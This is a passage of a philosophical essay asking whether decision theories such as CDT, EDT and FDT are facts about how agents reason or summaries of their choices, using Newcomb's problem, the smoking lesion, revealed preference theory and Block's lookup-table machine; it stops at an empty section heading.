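# Whether decision theories are facts about agents or summaries of their behaviour, and what that implies for evaluating them

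## Decision theories, predictors and the complaint that the test is rigged

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and what she wants. A decision problem specifies the available acts, the agent's beliefs, and how her payoff depends on her acts and on the world. Under the main theories, an agent should pick the act with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ over which probabilities to use. This difference doesn't affect most choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella, but it can matter when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs based on that prediction.

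People who argue about such cases often say that one agent "is a causal decision theorist", that another "follows functional decision theory", and that the second leaves with more money. What it takes to have a decision theory is less obvious than these phrases suggest, and how strongly the extra money supports the second agent's theory depends on it.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969 (Schmidtz and Wright, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The contents of box B depend on a predictor, a being or device that forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly. It has already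 put the million in box B if it expected her to one-box, and left the box empty otherwise. Nozick required that the agent have enormous confidence in the predictor, while *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets its accuracy at 99 per cent. The agent knows all of this.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
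| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the lower figure beats the upper one by $1,000. Taking both boxes is therefore the dominant act: it pays more whatever the predictor did. But most players never see two of the four cells, because the predictor is nearly always right. The averages are:

- One-boxers: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxers: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

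The predictor could be far less accurate than this. If it is equally accurate about both kinds of player, one-boxers win more on average at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent. Schmidtz and Wright also point out that the dominance of two-boxing depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the columns are instead "predictor right" and "predictor wrong", neither act does better in both.

### Three theories and their sums

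Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that an agent should choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected value. The EDT value of an act *a* is

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where *o* is a possible outcome, Σ means adding up over all the outcomes, U(o) is how much the agent values the outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability she gives it on the supposition that she does *a*. To learn that she was going to one-box would make her 99 per cent sure of a full box. Her sums are then the averages above, $990,000 against $11,000, and she one-boxes.

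Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value:

Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. The agent imagines intervening to set her act to *a*, which changes whatever the act causes and leaves the probability of everything else the same. The probability that box B is full therefore stays the same, since the predictor settled its contents earlier. If *q* is her probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both boxes whatever *q* is. Other versions of CDT don't use Pearl's notation, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they make equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold.

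Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed as a rival to both, is the theory that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of her decision function wherever that function is computed:

Σ P(o | do(F = a)) × U(o)

*F* is the output of her decision function, the rule that turns her beliefs and observations into an act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but nobody would imagine one giving a different answer while the other stayed the same. The predictor contains an accurate model of the agent, so when she imagines her function yielding "one box", she imagines the prediction changing too. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, as under EDT, so she one-boxes.

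FDT has a problem that the other two do not. Logic fixes a function's output for a given input, so an agent who asks what would happen if its own function gave a different output is asking about an impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and they say that working out what depends on *F* is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

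### The transparent boxes and the smoking lesion

In Newcomb's problem EDT and FDT agree. Two variants pull them apart.

The first makes both boxes transparent. The predictor has put the million in box B only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. (Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* notes why the prediction must be about that case. A predictor that simply rewarded one-boxing could not handle a player who takes both boxes when B is full and one when it is empty, because the player's choice would not match the prediction whether the predictor filled the box or left it empty.) Suppose the agent sees the million. Under CDT she should take both boxes, for the same reason as before. Under EDT she should also take both, because her choice is no longer evidence about money she can already see. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an EDT agent would therefore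 pay for a blindfold. Under FDT she should leave the $1,000, because the predictor acted on what her function yields for exactly this input, and agents whose function yields "take both" nearly always find box B empty.

The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms, has no predictor. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99 per cent of the time, the cancer; people without the lesion get cancer 1 per cent of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under CDT she should smoke, because abstaining cannot remove a lesion. Under FDT she should also smoke, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so nothing about it varies with *F*. Under EDT, on the usual account, she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence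 that she has the lesion. That evidence outweighs the $1,000 if it raises her probability of cancer by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Nozick described a similar case. Joe does not know which of two men is his father, and one of them carried a hereditary disease linked to a taste for academic life. Nozick thought it would be wild for Joe to choose a career in athletics to make the healthy man more likely to be his father.

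| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Smoke |
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Abstain |
| FDT | One box | One box | Smoke |

The EDT row is open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ellery Eells argued that an agent who reflects on her own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence her act could give her. If she can feel her craving for a cigarette, lighting one gives her no further evidence about the lesion. On this account, EDT agents smoke, but they also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and get as little money as causal decision theorists.

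Gibbard and Harper, who set out CDT in an influential 1978 paper, thought that a consistent agent must treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem alike, either two-boxing and smoking or one-boxing and abstaining. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an example involving two contracts. If a CDT agent is offered a contract that binds her to one-box before the prediction is made, she will sign it, because signing causes the predictor to fill the box. She will refuse a contract never to smoke, because signing it does nothing for her health. This does show that the two cases differ, but causal decision theorists say the difference no longer matters once the predictor has left.

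### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The taunt is a short form of the performance argument, which is that one decision theory is better than another because agents who have it get more of what they want.

1. In Newcomb's problem, agents who take one box end up on average with far more than agents who take both.
2. Anyone who understands the set-up can foresee this.
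3. By CDT, the rational choice is to take both.
4. A correct theory of rational choice does not favour an act that foreseeably leaves agents poorer than others who face the same choice.
5. So CDT is not the correct theory.

Few dispute the first three premises, so the debate is mainly about the fourth. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents this debate as a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer who has just left a game show with a million dollars, and Chloe, a two-boxer who left with a thousand. Chloe suggests that she was just unlucky. Erica replies that whatever is rational to choose once is rational every time one faces the same choice, and that luck evens out over many rounds, so the long-run results show what a single round was worth.

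The original reply comes from Gibbard and Harper. Lewis took it up in a short paper named after the taunt, *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). Two-boxers, he wrote, never had any choice about whether to have a million. By the time they chose, there was no million to be had, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone predicts behaviour very well and "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis preferred "pre-rewarded", so that nobody would think the choice had caused the money to be there.

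Gallow credits Gibbard and Harper with a further argument, which uses the transparent boxes. A third contestant, Fred, sees a million dollars in his box, takes it, and leaves the $1,000. Erica thinks Fred was foolish, but he is richer than Erica, who saw an empty box in that game. If riches prove rationality, then Fred was rational. Erica can avoid this conclusion by saying that she and Fred had different evidence and so did not face the same choice, which is why premise 4 needs its last few words. But the argument only works against someone who agrees that Fred was foolish, and a functional decision theorist thinks he did exactly the right thing.

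Chloe's more general complaint is that one-boxers and two-boxers do not get the same opportunities. With a 99 per cent predictor, box B is full in only 1 per cent of a two-boxer's rounds. Over those rounds two-boxing averages $11,000, and one-boxing would have averaged $10,000. Over a one-boxer's rounds, one-boxing averages $990,000, and two-boxing would have averaged $991,000. Given the same opportunities, then, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. This is a good answer to the taunt, but it does not generalise easily. Gallow describes a game in which a player opens either a black door or a white door. A predictor that is right 80 per cent of the time puts $100 behind the door it expects her not to open. Whichever door she chooses, she averages $20, and the other door would have averaged $80 over the same rounds. By Chloe's test both choices are irrational, so she has to revise the test to compare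 strategies instead of single acts.

Lewis did not think that his reply would convert anyone. He asked whether one-boxers must at least accept the general moral, that a good enough predictor could make rationality unprofitable whatever rationality turned out to be, and concluded with regret that they need not. To make rationality by EDT's standard unprofitable, the predictor would have to promise the million to whoever makes the choice that is irrational by EDT. If that choice were one-boxing, the million would make one-boxing excellent news and therefore rational by EDT. The same would happen if it were two-boxing. If the two acts were tied, neither would be irrational, so there would never be a million, and two-boxing would beat one-boxing by $1,000, which contradicts the tie. No such problem can exist. A one-boxer who knows in advance how the rewards work can never lose out by doing what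 she regards as rational, so she has no reason to grant that rational people sometimes do. Lewis called the result a standoff, and Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), defends the same verdict, that the argument does not resolve the debate over CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the reply assumes what it should prove. They agree that one can build a problem to reward any theory, even a silly one. "Alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, would do very well against a predictor who paid only those who follow it. But everyone already knows from other problems that the alphabetical rule is bad, while the irrationality of one-boxing is still in dispute. They add that Newcomb's predictor, unlike the one who rewards the alphabetical rule, does not look at how an agent arrives at her decision, which is roughly what they mean by a fair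 problem. In an earlier essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky argues that the predictor cares which choice we make and not how we make it, and that no one should claim to be more rational than a person whose mere choice she envies.

James Joyce, a causal decision theorist whom Yudkowsky quotes at length, answered the charge of envy. His two-boxer, Rachel, admits that she wishes she were the type who refuses the $1,000. She wants the options that such people get, but she still thinks that anyone with those options should take the $1,000. A forum reply to Yudkowsky, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, argues more generally that outside parties can reward people for all sorts of dispositions, including a disposition to believe the conclusions of bad arguments, without making what those people then do any more reasonable. A disposition here is what an agent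 would choose in a given problem, whether or not she ever faces it. One can consistently hold that it pays to have the one-boxing disposition and that one-boxing is a mistake.

### Poor because of the choice, or because of the theory?

The accounts above differ on what the predictor rewards. Lewis moves from irrational choices to irrational people, Yudkowsky's imaginary two-boxer complains about rewards for irrational dispositions, and Rachel talks of types. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that their equation for EDT can serve as a constraint on an agent's probabilities, as advice about how to picture the consequences of an act, or as an algorithm that a person or machine could carry out step by step, and they treat the equation for CDT the same way. None of these writers is being careless, but the claim they all start from, "CDT agents end up poor", can mean at least three things.

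On the behavioural reading, having a decision theory means that one's actual and possible choices fit its pattern, so the claim is that people who choose as a causal decision theorist would, whatever their reasons, end up poor. On the internal reading, having a theory means that a certain kind of reasoning or computation produces one's choices, so the claim is that people who work out causal expected values and act on the answer end up poor. On the normative reading, a decision theory is a standard for judging acts, whether or not any agent follows or fits it, and the claim is only that the acts that meet CDT's standard in this problem are associated with small payoffs.

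Suppose three people play Newcomb's problem. Carl calculates causal expected values and takes both boxes. Dora has never heard of decision theory and takes both because she always takes any money on offer. Evan calculates just as Carl does, but he habitually misreads labels, as the predictor knows, and he takes only box B. Carl and Dora each get $1,000, while Evan gets $1 million.

If having CDT is a matter of how one reasons, Carl and Evan have it and Dora does not. The payoffs then depend on the choice, not the theory, and the complaint that the predictor is biased against causal decision theorists looks wrong. If having CDT is a matter of how one chooses, Carl and Dora are alike as far as this problem goes, and two-boxing is part of having the theory. Penalising the choice then means penalising part of the theory, and anyone who wants to say that the predictor did one and not the other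 has to point to the players' choices in other problems. If CDT is only a standard, the predictor could not have punished anybody for having it. Gibbard and Harper could still complain that the payoffs reward acts that are wrong by the true standard, but that leads back to Lewis's standoff, because the two sides disagree about which standard is the true one.

The difficulty is sharper in the transparent version. Carl walks in, sees that box B is empty, and takes his $1,000, as almost anyone would. He missed out on the million because the predictor acted on what he would have done had both boxes been full, a choice he never gets to make. One can call that hypothetical response a choice of Carl's or part of the theory he has, and the facts of the case don't settle which.

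## A decision theory as a summary of choices

In Newcomb's problem, Carl takes both boxes after reasoning that he should, and Dora takes both because she grabs any money on offer. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty for both of them. This is a reason to classify agents by their choices, and ignore their reasoning, when explaining their payoffs. The behavioural reading does so, and counts Dora as a causal decision theorist, like Carl, if her choices in other problems would match his.

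Economists have a well-developed version of this idea, called revealed preference theory. It defines a preference as a pattern of choices rather than, as in everyday speech, the feeling or judgement that leads to those choices. On this definition, Ann prefers tea to coffee if she takes tea when she can have either, or would take it given the chance. Utilities and probabilities are then a compact way of writing down many such preferences.

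### What a representation theorem proves

It isn't obvious that choices could pin down anything as precise as a probability. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out in 1926 how they might. In outline, take two prizes, A and B, with A the better, and a coin whose landing the agent doesn't care about in itself. Suppose she is indifferent between "A if heads, B if tails" and "B if heads, A if tails". If she maximises expected utility, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Now give A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0. A prize that she would swap evenly for either gamble has a utility of 0.5, and further gambles of the same sort fill in the rest of the scale. Her beliefs come last. If she values "A if it rains, B if it doesn't" exactly as much as a prize with utility 0.3, her probability *p* of rain is 0.3, because

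*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 0.3

The method fails if her preferences are inconsistent, for instance if she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. A representation theorem starts from conditions, called axioms, that rule out such inconsistencies. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) gives the typical form. For any agent whose preferences obey the axioms, there is a probability function and a utility function such that she prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

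The best-known theorem is the statistician Leonard Savage's, from 1954. Savage treats an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, drawing on mathematics by Ethan Bolker, instead treats acts, states and outcomes as propositions. An agent can therefore have probabilities for her own acts, and the resulting formula is EDT's. Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms also generally allow more than one assignment of probabilities. James Joyce's 1999 theorem is broader and covers any theory on which an agent maximises expected utility, given her beliefs about what would happen if she performed each act. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Joyce's remark that causal and evidential theorists agree on how to value prospects and differ only on the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent should assess her acts. They add that the theorem covers FDT too.

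This is a serious limitation here, because if we know that an agent obeys Joyce's axioms, we can conclude only that she maximises some kind of expected value. Whether she does so as CDT, EDT or FDT prescribes depends on what she holds fixed when she imagines acting otherwise, and the axioms don't specify that.

Savage's theorem has a similar gap, because whether a one-boxer who only wants money fits the theory depends on how the observer divides the possibilities into states. If the states are a full and an empty box B, two-boxing dominates, so no probabilities make one-boxing the better act. But if the states are a right and a wrong predictor, a probability of 0.99 that the predictor is right is more than enough to make one-boxing better.

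### What the theorem leaves open about the mind

Even where a theorem yields unique probabilities, the agent may not have them in her head. Meacham and Weisberg point out that one can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one. In their other example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, in the sense of his dispositions to act, unchanged. Holmes is now confident that a certain action will endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he takes the action that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg argue that ruling out such a state requires an extra assumption about how minds work, which the theorem doesn't provide.

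Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, found that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Suppose Bea gives rain a probability of 0.3 and can bet on it, with a utility of 10 if she wins and 0 if she loses. The bet is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to her. If we replace each probability *p* with 9*p* + 1, her degree of belief becomes 3.7 in rain and 7.3 in dry weather. To keep her preferences the same, we also change the rule for valuing an act. For each outcome, we multiply the utility by the degree of belief and subtract the utility once, then add up the results. The bet is now worth (3.7 × 10 − 10) + (7.3 × 0 − 0) = 27. The value of every act is multiplied by nine in this way, so Bea's ranking stays the same.

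This could be just a change of units, like giving a temperature in Fahrenheit, but other cases are harder to dismiss that way. The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* sets out six descriptions that fit the same preferences. In one, the agent values things differently in different states of the world. Bea might give rain a probability of 0.6 and get a utility of only 5 from winning when it rains, perhaps because bad weather spoils her fun. The bet is again worth 3. But a person who expects rain and can't enjoy herself in it is in a different state of mind from one who expects sunshine. If preferences are all there is, the six descriptions must all mean the same thing. According to the draft, four of them do, including Zynda's, but the other two describe different psychologies.

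### Should one stop at behaviour?

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer would regard these differences as outside the scope of their work. In *The case for mindless economics* (2008), they defend a strict form of revealed preference theory, which Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, break down into three claims: only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and a theory should represent choices, ideally as maximising something. On this view, if FDT and a rival theory implied the same choices in every case, they would be the same theory.

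Dietrich and List answer that a theory can be about something other than the evidence scientists use for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could therefore accept only choices as evidence and still hold that preferences and beliefs are real states that cause those choices. Dietrich and List also see no reason why the evidence should stay limited to choices, since physicists have found ways to detect particles that were once only theoretical.

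The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple and takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, she takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size produces both choices, but politeness explains them. So could anxiety about her hosts' opinion, or a complicated ranking in which the value of an apple depends on which others are on offer. All three explanations fit what she did, but they imply different things about what she would say if asked and what she would do on other occasions.

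*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) gives the best recent defence of the behavioural view, and it doesn't depend on Gul and Pesendorfer's strictness. It starts from the variety of ways in which people choose, including long deliberation, habit, impulse and a sense of duty. Researchers have also applied decision theory with some success to rats, pigeons and monkeys, and economists apply it to firms. If their choices are consistent, one can use the same formal theory for all these agents without knowing what goes on inside them.

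Thoma also argues that those who read preferences as mental states don't get the explanations they want. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, and her flatmate explains that she likes the taste of coffee better but wanted to stay calm for a meeting. The flatmate cites ordinary, coarse attitudes, but a consistent decision-theoretic model needs a much finer-grained preference, such as one for tea of a decent quality, on a morning with an important meeting, when it isn't the last bag, over coffee in the same circumstances. Thoma doubts that people usually have mental states this detailed. She thinks it is more economical to treat the fine-grained preference as a description of what she would choose, and to infer the coarse attitudes from the overall pattern of choices.

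This argument is strong for preferences about drinks but weaker for decision theories, because the reasons that divide Chloe from Erica are coarse. A two-boxer can easily think "the money is already there or it isn't", and that may well be why she takes both boxes.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises two difficulties. First, a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the agent believes. A diner who prefers lamb may order fish because she wrongly believes the lamb has run out. Second, people have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as which move an opponent will make in a game. Thoma addresses the first difficulty in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She accepts that economists must describe the options as the agent sees them, which brings in some facts about the agent's mind, but holds that a preference among those options can still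 be a matter of choice. Described this way, the diner chose fish from a menu that, as far as she knew, had no lamb on it.

This concession may matter little for economics, but it matters a lot in Newcomb's problem, because an EDT agent's choice there depends on what it believes about the predictor. If it thinks the predictor is a fraud who guesses at random, it will take both boxes, as any CDT agent would.

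Buchak (2009), reviewing Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, sets out a further complaint, that revealed preferences can neither guide choices nor explain them. If utility merely measures preference, and preference is whatever an agent chooses, the theory can require her to make her preferences consistent, but it can't restrict what she does in a new situation. Counting only "considered" preferences, where her choices match what she says she prefers, doesn't help. When the two don't match, she has to decide which to endorse, and for that she needs a considered preference between them. Revealed preferences also can't explain her choices, because a preference that consists in choosing can't cause the choice.

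On the last point, Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that one can explain a choice by fitting it into a wider pattern, without citing its causes. In 1949 the economist Ian Little offered the comparison of a map of England, which explains the terrain even though the mapmaker worked only from the terrain. The dispute continues, and Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds it surprising that the theory has survived such heavy criticism for so long.

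### Eight patterns, three theories

Newcomb's problem, the transparent boxes and the smoking lesion each offer two acts, so there are eight possible combinations of choices.

| Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Smoking lesion | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | Two boxes | Smoke | CDT |
| One box | Two boxes | Abstain | EDT |
| One box | One box | Smoke | FDT |
| One box | Two boxes | Smoke | No named theory |
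| One box | One box | Abstain | No named theory |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | Abstain | No named theory |
| Two boxes | One box | Smoke | No named theory |
| Two boxes | One box | Abstain | No named theory |

In each problem, one of the named theories recommends a different choice from the other two: CDT in Newcomb's problem, FDT with the transparent boxes and EDT in the smoking lesion. If an observer already knows that an agent has one of the three, they can tell which from the agent's choices in any two of the problems.

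Without that assumption, the agent may be in one of the other rows. She might take one box in Newcomb's problem, take both when she can see the million, and smoke. She then chooses like an EDT agent when there is a predictor and like a CDT agent when there is a disease. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that a person could outdo both theories by judicious switching, and she does so over these three problems. Her row is as good a pattern as any other. If CDT's row counts as a decision theory and hers doesn't, the reason must be that a short rule produces CDT's row and also gives answers in problems nobody has thought of yet.

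The third column of the EDT row is also doubtful. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be a sign of the lesion. For the example to work, the EDT agent must live among people who decide differently from her, not know that they do, and be unsure of her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

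CDT agents choose the two-box, two-box, smoke row, but so do the reflective EDT agents whom Eells described. A fourth problem, Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem, can tell them apart. An agent may take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. A CDT agent takes the $100, since her choice has no effect on cosmic rays. If an EDT agent is almost sure that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had struck, leaving her $900 worse off, so she takes the $1. Examining her own desires doesn't help, because the ray interferes after she has made up her mind.

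But an EDT agent who is almost sure that she will take the $100 does so, because she would regard taking the $1 as evidence of a ray. An agent who leaves with $100 may thus have either theory, and the observer needs another problem to tell which. Four problems with two options each allow 16 patterns of choices, and ten allow 1,024. FDT's row is no more reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects a policy, a rule assigning an act to each observation the agent might make, instead of a single act. They say that the two versions agree on every problem in their paper but differ on some problems with several agents.

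### The same choices from different theories

More test problems will not remove every ambiguity. In the smoking lesion problem, an observer would see both CDT and FDT agents smoke, but the two agents calculate the advantage of smoking differently. The CDT agent values smoking $1,000 more than abstaining. For the FDT agent, Yudkowsky and Soares model the lesion as giving people a liking for smoking, so that people with and without the lesion run different decision functions, and the agent cannot tell which one she is running. The output of the smoking-lover's function matters only if she is running that function, so she calculates the advantage of smoking as *p* × $1,000, where *p* is her probability of having the lesion. If *p* is 0.2, the advantage is $200.

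In that case the theories at least recommend different acts elsewhere. A deeper ambiguity arises because one can change an agent's theory and her beliefs together. Take any EDT agent, with her probabilities P(o | a) for each outcome given each act. Now imagine a CDT agent who wants the same things and who believes that her acts *cause* the outcomes with exactly those probabilities:

P(o | do(a)) = P(o | a)

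Suppose a CDT agent believes that taking one box causes the predictor to have filled it, and that smoking causes cancer. She takes one box, abstains from smoking, and takes both boxes once she can see the million. Her choices match EDT's row because, given her beliefs, the formulas for CDT and EDT give every act the same value. An FDT agent who believed that the lesion contained a working model of her reasoning would leave the $1,000 in both versions of Newcomb's problem and abstain from smoking, which puts her in a row with no named theory.

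The tickle defence, Eells's argument that a smoker already has the bad news from her craving, works the same way in reverse. It keeps the EDT formula but adds to what the agent knows about her own desires, and she then chooses as a CDT agent would. Wolfgang Spohn noted an extreme case in 1977. If an EDT agent is certain that she will two-box, she gives one-boxing a probability of zero and has no conditional probabilities for evaluating it, so she two-boxes whatever she knows about the predictor.

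An observer can also fit the same choices by attributing different desires to the agent. A CDT agent who thinks taking both boxes is greedy, and would give up more than $1,000 to avoid being greedy, will take one. Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* describes the general worry. Suppose someone prefers *b* to *a*, *c* to *b*, and *a* to *c*. An observer can remove the cycle by treating "*a* when the alternative is *b*" and "*a* when the alternative is *c*" as different outcomes. If observers can always do this, the axioms don't rule out any choices. The philosopher John Broome proposes adding requirements of indifference, which make it irrational to care about certain distinctions. But we can't find those requirements by observing what people choose.

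A defender of the behavioural reading can say that absurd beliefs and peculiar desires would show up in other choices, and often they would. The CDT agent who believes in backward causation should bet that if somebody forces a stranger to leave the $1,000, after the prediction, the stranger's box will turn out to be full. An EDT agent who understands the game would not take that bet. Even so, the observer has to assume that each agent's beliefs stay consistent from one choice to the next. One can work out an agent's beliefs from her choices if one knows her theory, as Ramsey did, or work out her theory if one knows her beliefs, but one can't get both from choices alone. The behavioural reading of "she has CDT" therefore has to take the agent's beliefs as given, which is much more than strict revealed preference theorists allow themselves.

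### Actual choices and possible ones

In its weak version, the behavioural reading counts only the choices an agent actually makes, not those she would make in other situations. A decision theory can then be a true summary of her record, but for almost everyone that record is useless for telling which theory she follows. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT, EDT and FDT agree whenever everything correlated with an agent's act is something her act causes. A person who never meets a predictor, or anything relevantly like one, could live a long life in which all her choices fit all three theories. Carl's choice at the transparent boxes doesn't show which theory he follows either, since an FDT agent who saw an empty box B would also take the $1,000.

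The complaint that predictors punish a theory also makes no sense under the weak version. If CDT only summarized choices already made, a newcomer whose past choices fit all three theories would have no particular theory for the predictor to punish.

The strong version of the reading counts all the agent's dispositions, including what she would choose in problems she never faces. On this version, Carl does have CDT when he walks in, because he would have taken both boxes if he had seen the million. Thoma's account of preference allows for such hypothetical choices. Hausman objects that a hypothetical choice is not a choice. Anyone who says that Carl would take both boxes is making a prediction, and is crediting him with a present disposition to choose in a certain way if he comes to believe certain things. Hausman counts that disposition as a mental state.

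Dietrich and List would presumably agree, since they think that playing the right role in producing choices is good evidence that something is a mental state, and perhaps all it takes to be one. Clarke (2020) objects in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* that if mental states are whatever plays such a role, then hypotheses about them become hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs, and mentalism is no longer sharply distinct from behaviourism.

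The strong version therefore covers what an agent would do, whereas a list of purchases records only what someone has done. What Carl would do on seeing a million dollars is a fact about him before he enters the room, just as sugar is soluble while it is still dry. The predictor's success depends on such facts. The strong version still leaves out whatever in Carl makes them true. If another agent would choose as he does in every possible problem, she has the same decision theory by this standard, even if Carl calculates causal expected values and she looks up her answers in an enormous table.

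## A decision theory as a fact about how an agent reasons

On the internal reading, an agent has CDT only if the right kind of reasoning or computation produces her choices. It therefore matters that Carl calculates, whereas Tilda only looks up her answers in an enormous table.

"The right kind" could mean at least three things:

- Conscious application: the agent has the theory in mind and works out from it what to do.
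- Causal role: the agent has inner states that play the parts of the theory's probabilities, utilities and expected values, and these states cause her choices. She need not be aware of them.
- Computation: some physical process in the agent computes the theory's function, which takes her beliefs, desires and observations as inputs and gives an act as output.

On the causal-role version, a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem must have some state that represents how likely box B is to be full. That state must stay the same whether she is considering taking one box or two, whereas in an EDT or FDT agent it must change. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly describe an agent that has a model of the world and makes an altered copy of it for each act. The theories differ over what goes into the model and how to alter it. The model could be a set of conscious beliefs or a pattern in a neural network.

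People rarely apply a decision theory consciously. The philosopher William MacAskill writes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that he doesn't run CDT, EDT or FDT, because his brain couldn't handle the calculations, and that he nearly always uses rough rules instead. No one could apply a theory consciously to every choice. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that if acting intelligently always meant consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule, which people can also do well or badly, would mean consulting another rule first, and so on without end. Carl has to choose whether to calculate, for how long, and which outcomes to include, and at some point he must make one of these choices without calculating first.

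### A table with all the answers

Tilda is adapted from a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party always replies sensibly. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins the way the current one has, and types the next line. It can reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers.

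Tilda's table would be large. Suppose it covered only problems with two acts, two states that the acts can't affect, payoffs in whole dollars below $1,000, and probabilities in whole percentages. Each of the four payoffs has 1,000 possible values and the probability has 101, so the table would have about 100 trillion entries. It would have to be even larger to include Newcomb's problem, which has a million-dollar payoff. But the number of entries would still be finite, and Block argues that a table could in principle cover all human behaviour, since our senses can register only a limited number of differences in a given time.

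Tilda does not consciously apply CDT. She applies the rule "do what the table lists", and she may never have heard of causal expected value. She fails the causal-role version too. If Carl's way of multiplying probabilities by payoffs went slightly wrong, he would make mistakes about umbrellas, bets and boxes alike, whereas an error in one of Tilda's table entries would lead to a mistake only in that problem. Nothing in her represents an expected value, and whoever compiled the table did the calculation behind each entry.

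Under the computation version, though, Tilda has CDT. A mathematical function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, and her table pairs each problem with the right act under CDT. This version is therefore barely stricter than the behavioural reading. To exclude her, a definition would have to require a particular algorithm for calculating the function.

One could object that excluding Tilda is a prejudice in favour of minds like ours. Block answers a similar charge by imagining Martians who behave as we do but whose minds work on different principles. He counts them as intelligent and claims only that some kinds of processing are too poor to amount to intelligence. Similarly, one can say that some kinds of processing are too poor to amount to CDT, even if an agent might carry it out with a pencil, with neurons or by feel. A reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's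 lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. This is hard to apply to Tilda, since by stipulation she chooses as Carl does in every problem. The difference between them might show if she were asked to explain a choice, but explaining is not part of any of the three theories.

### Which rule is Carl following?

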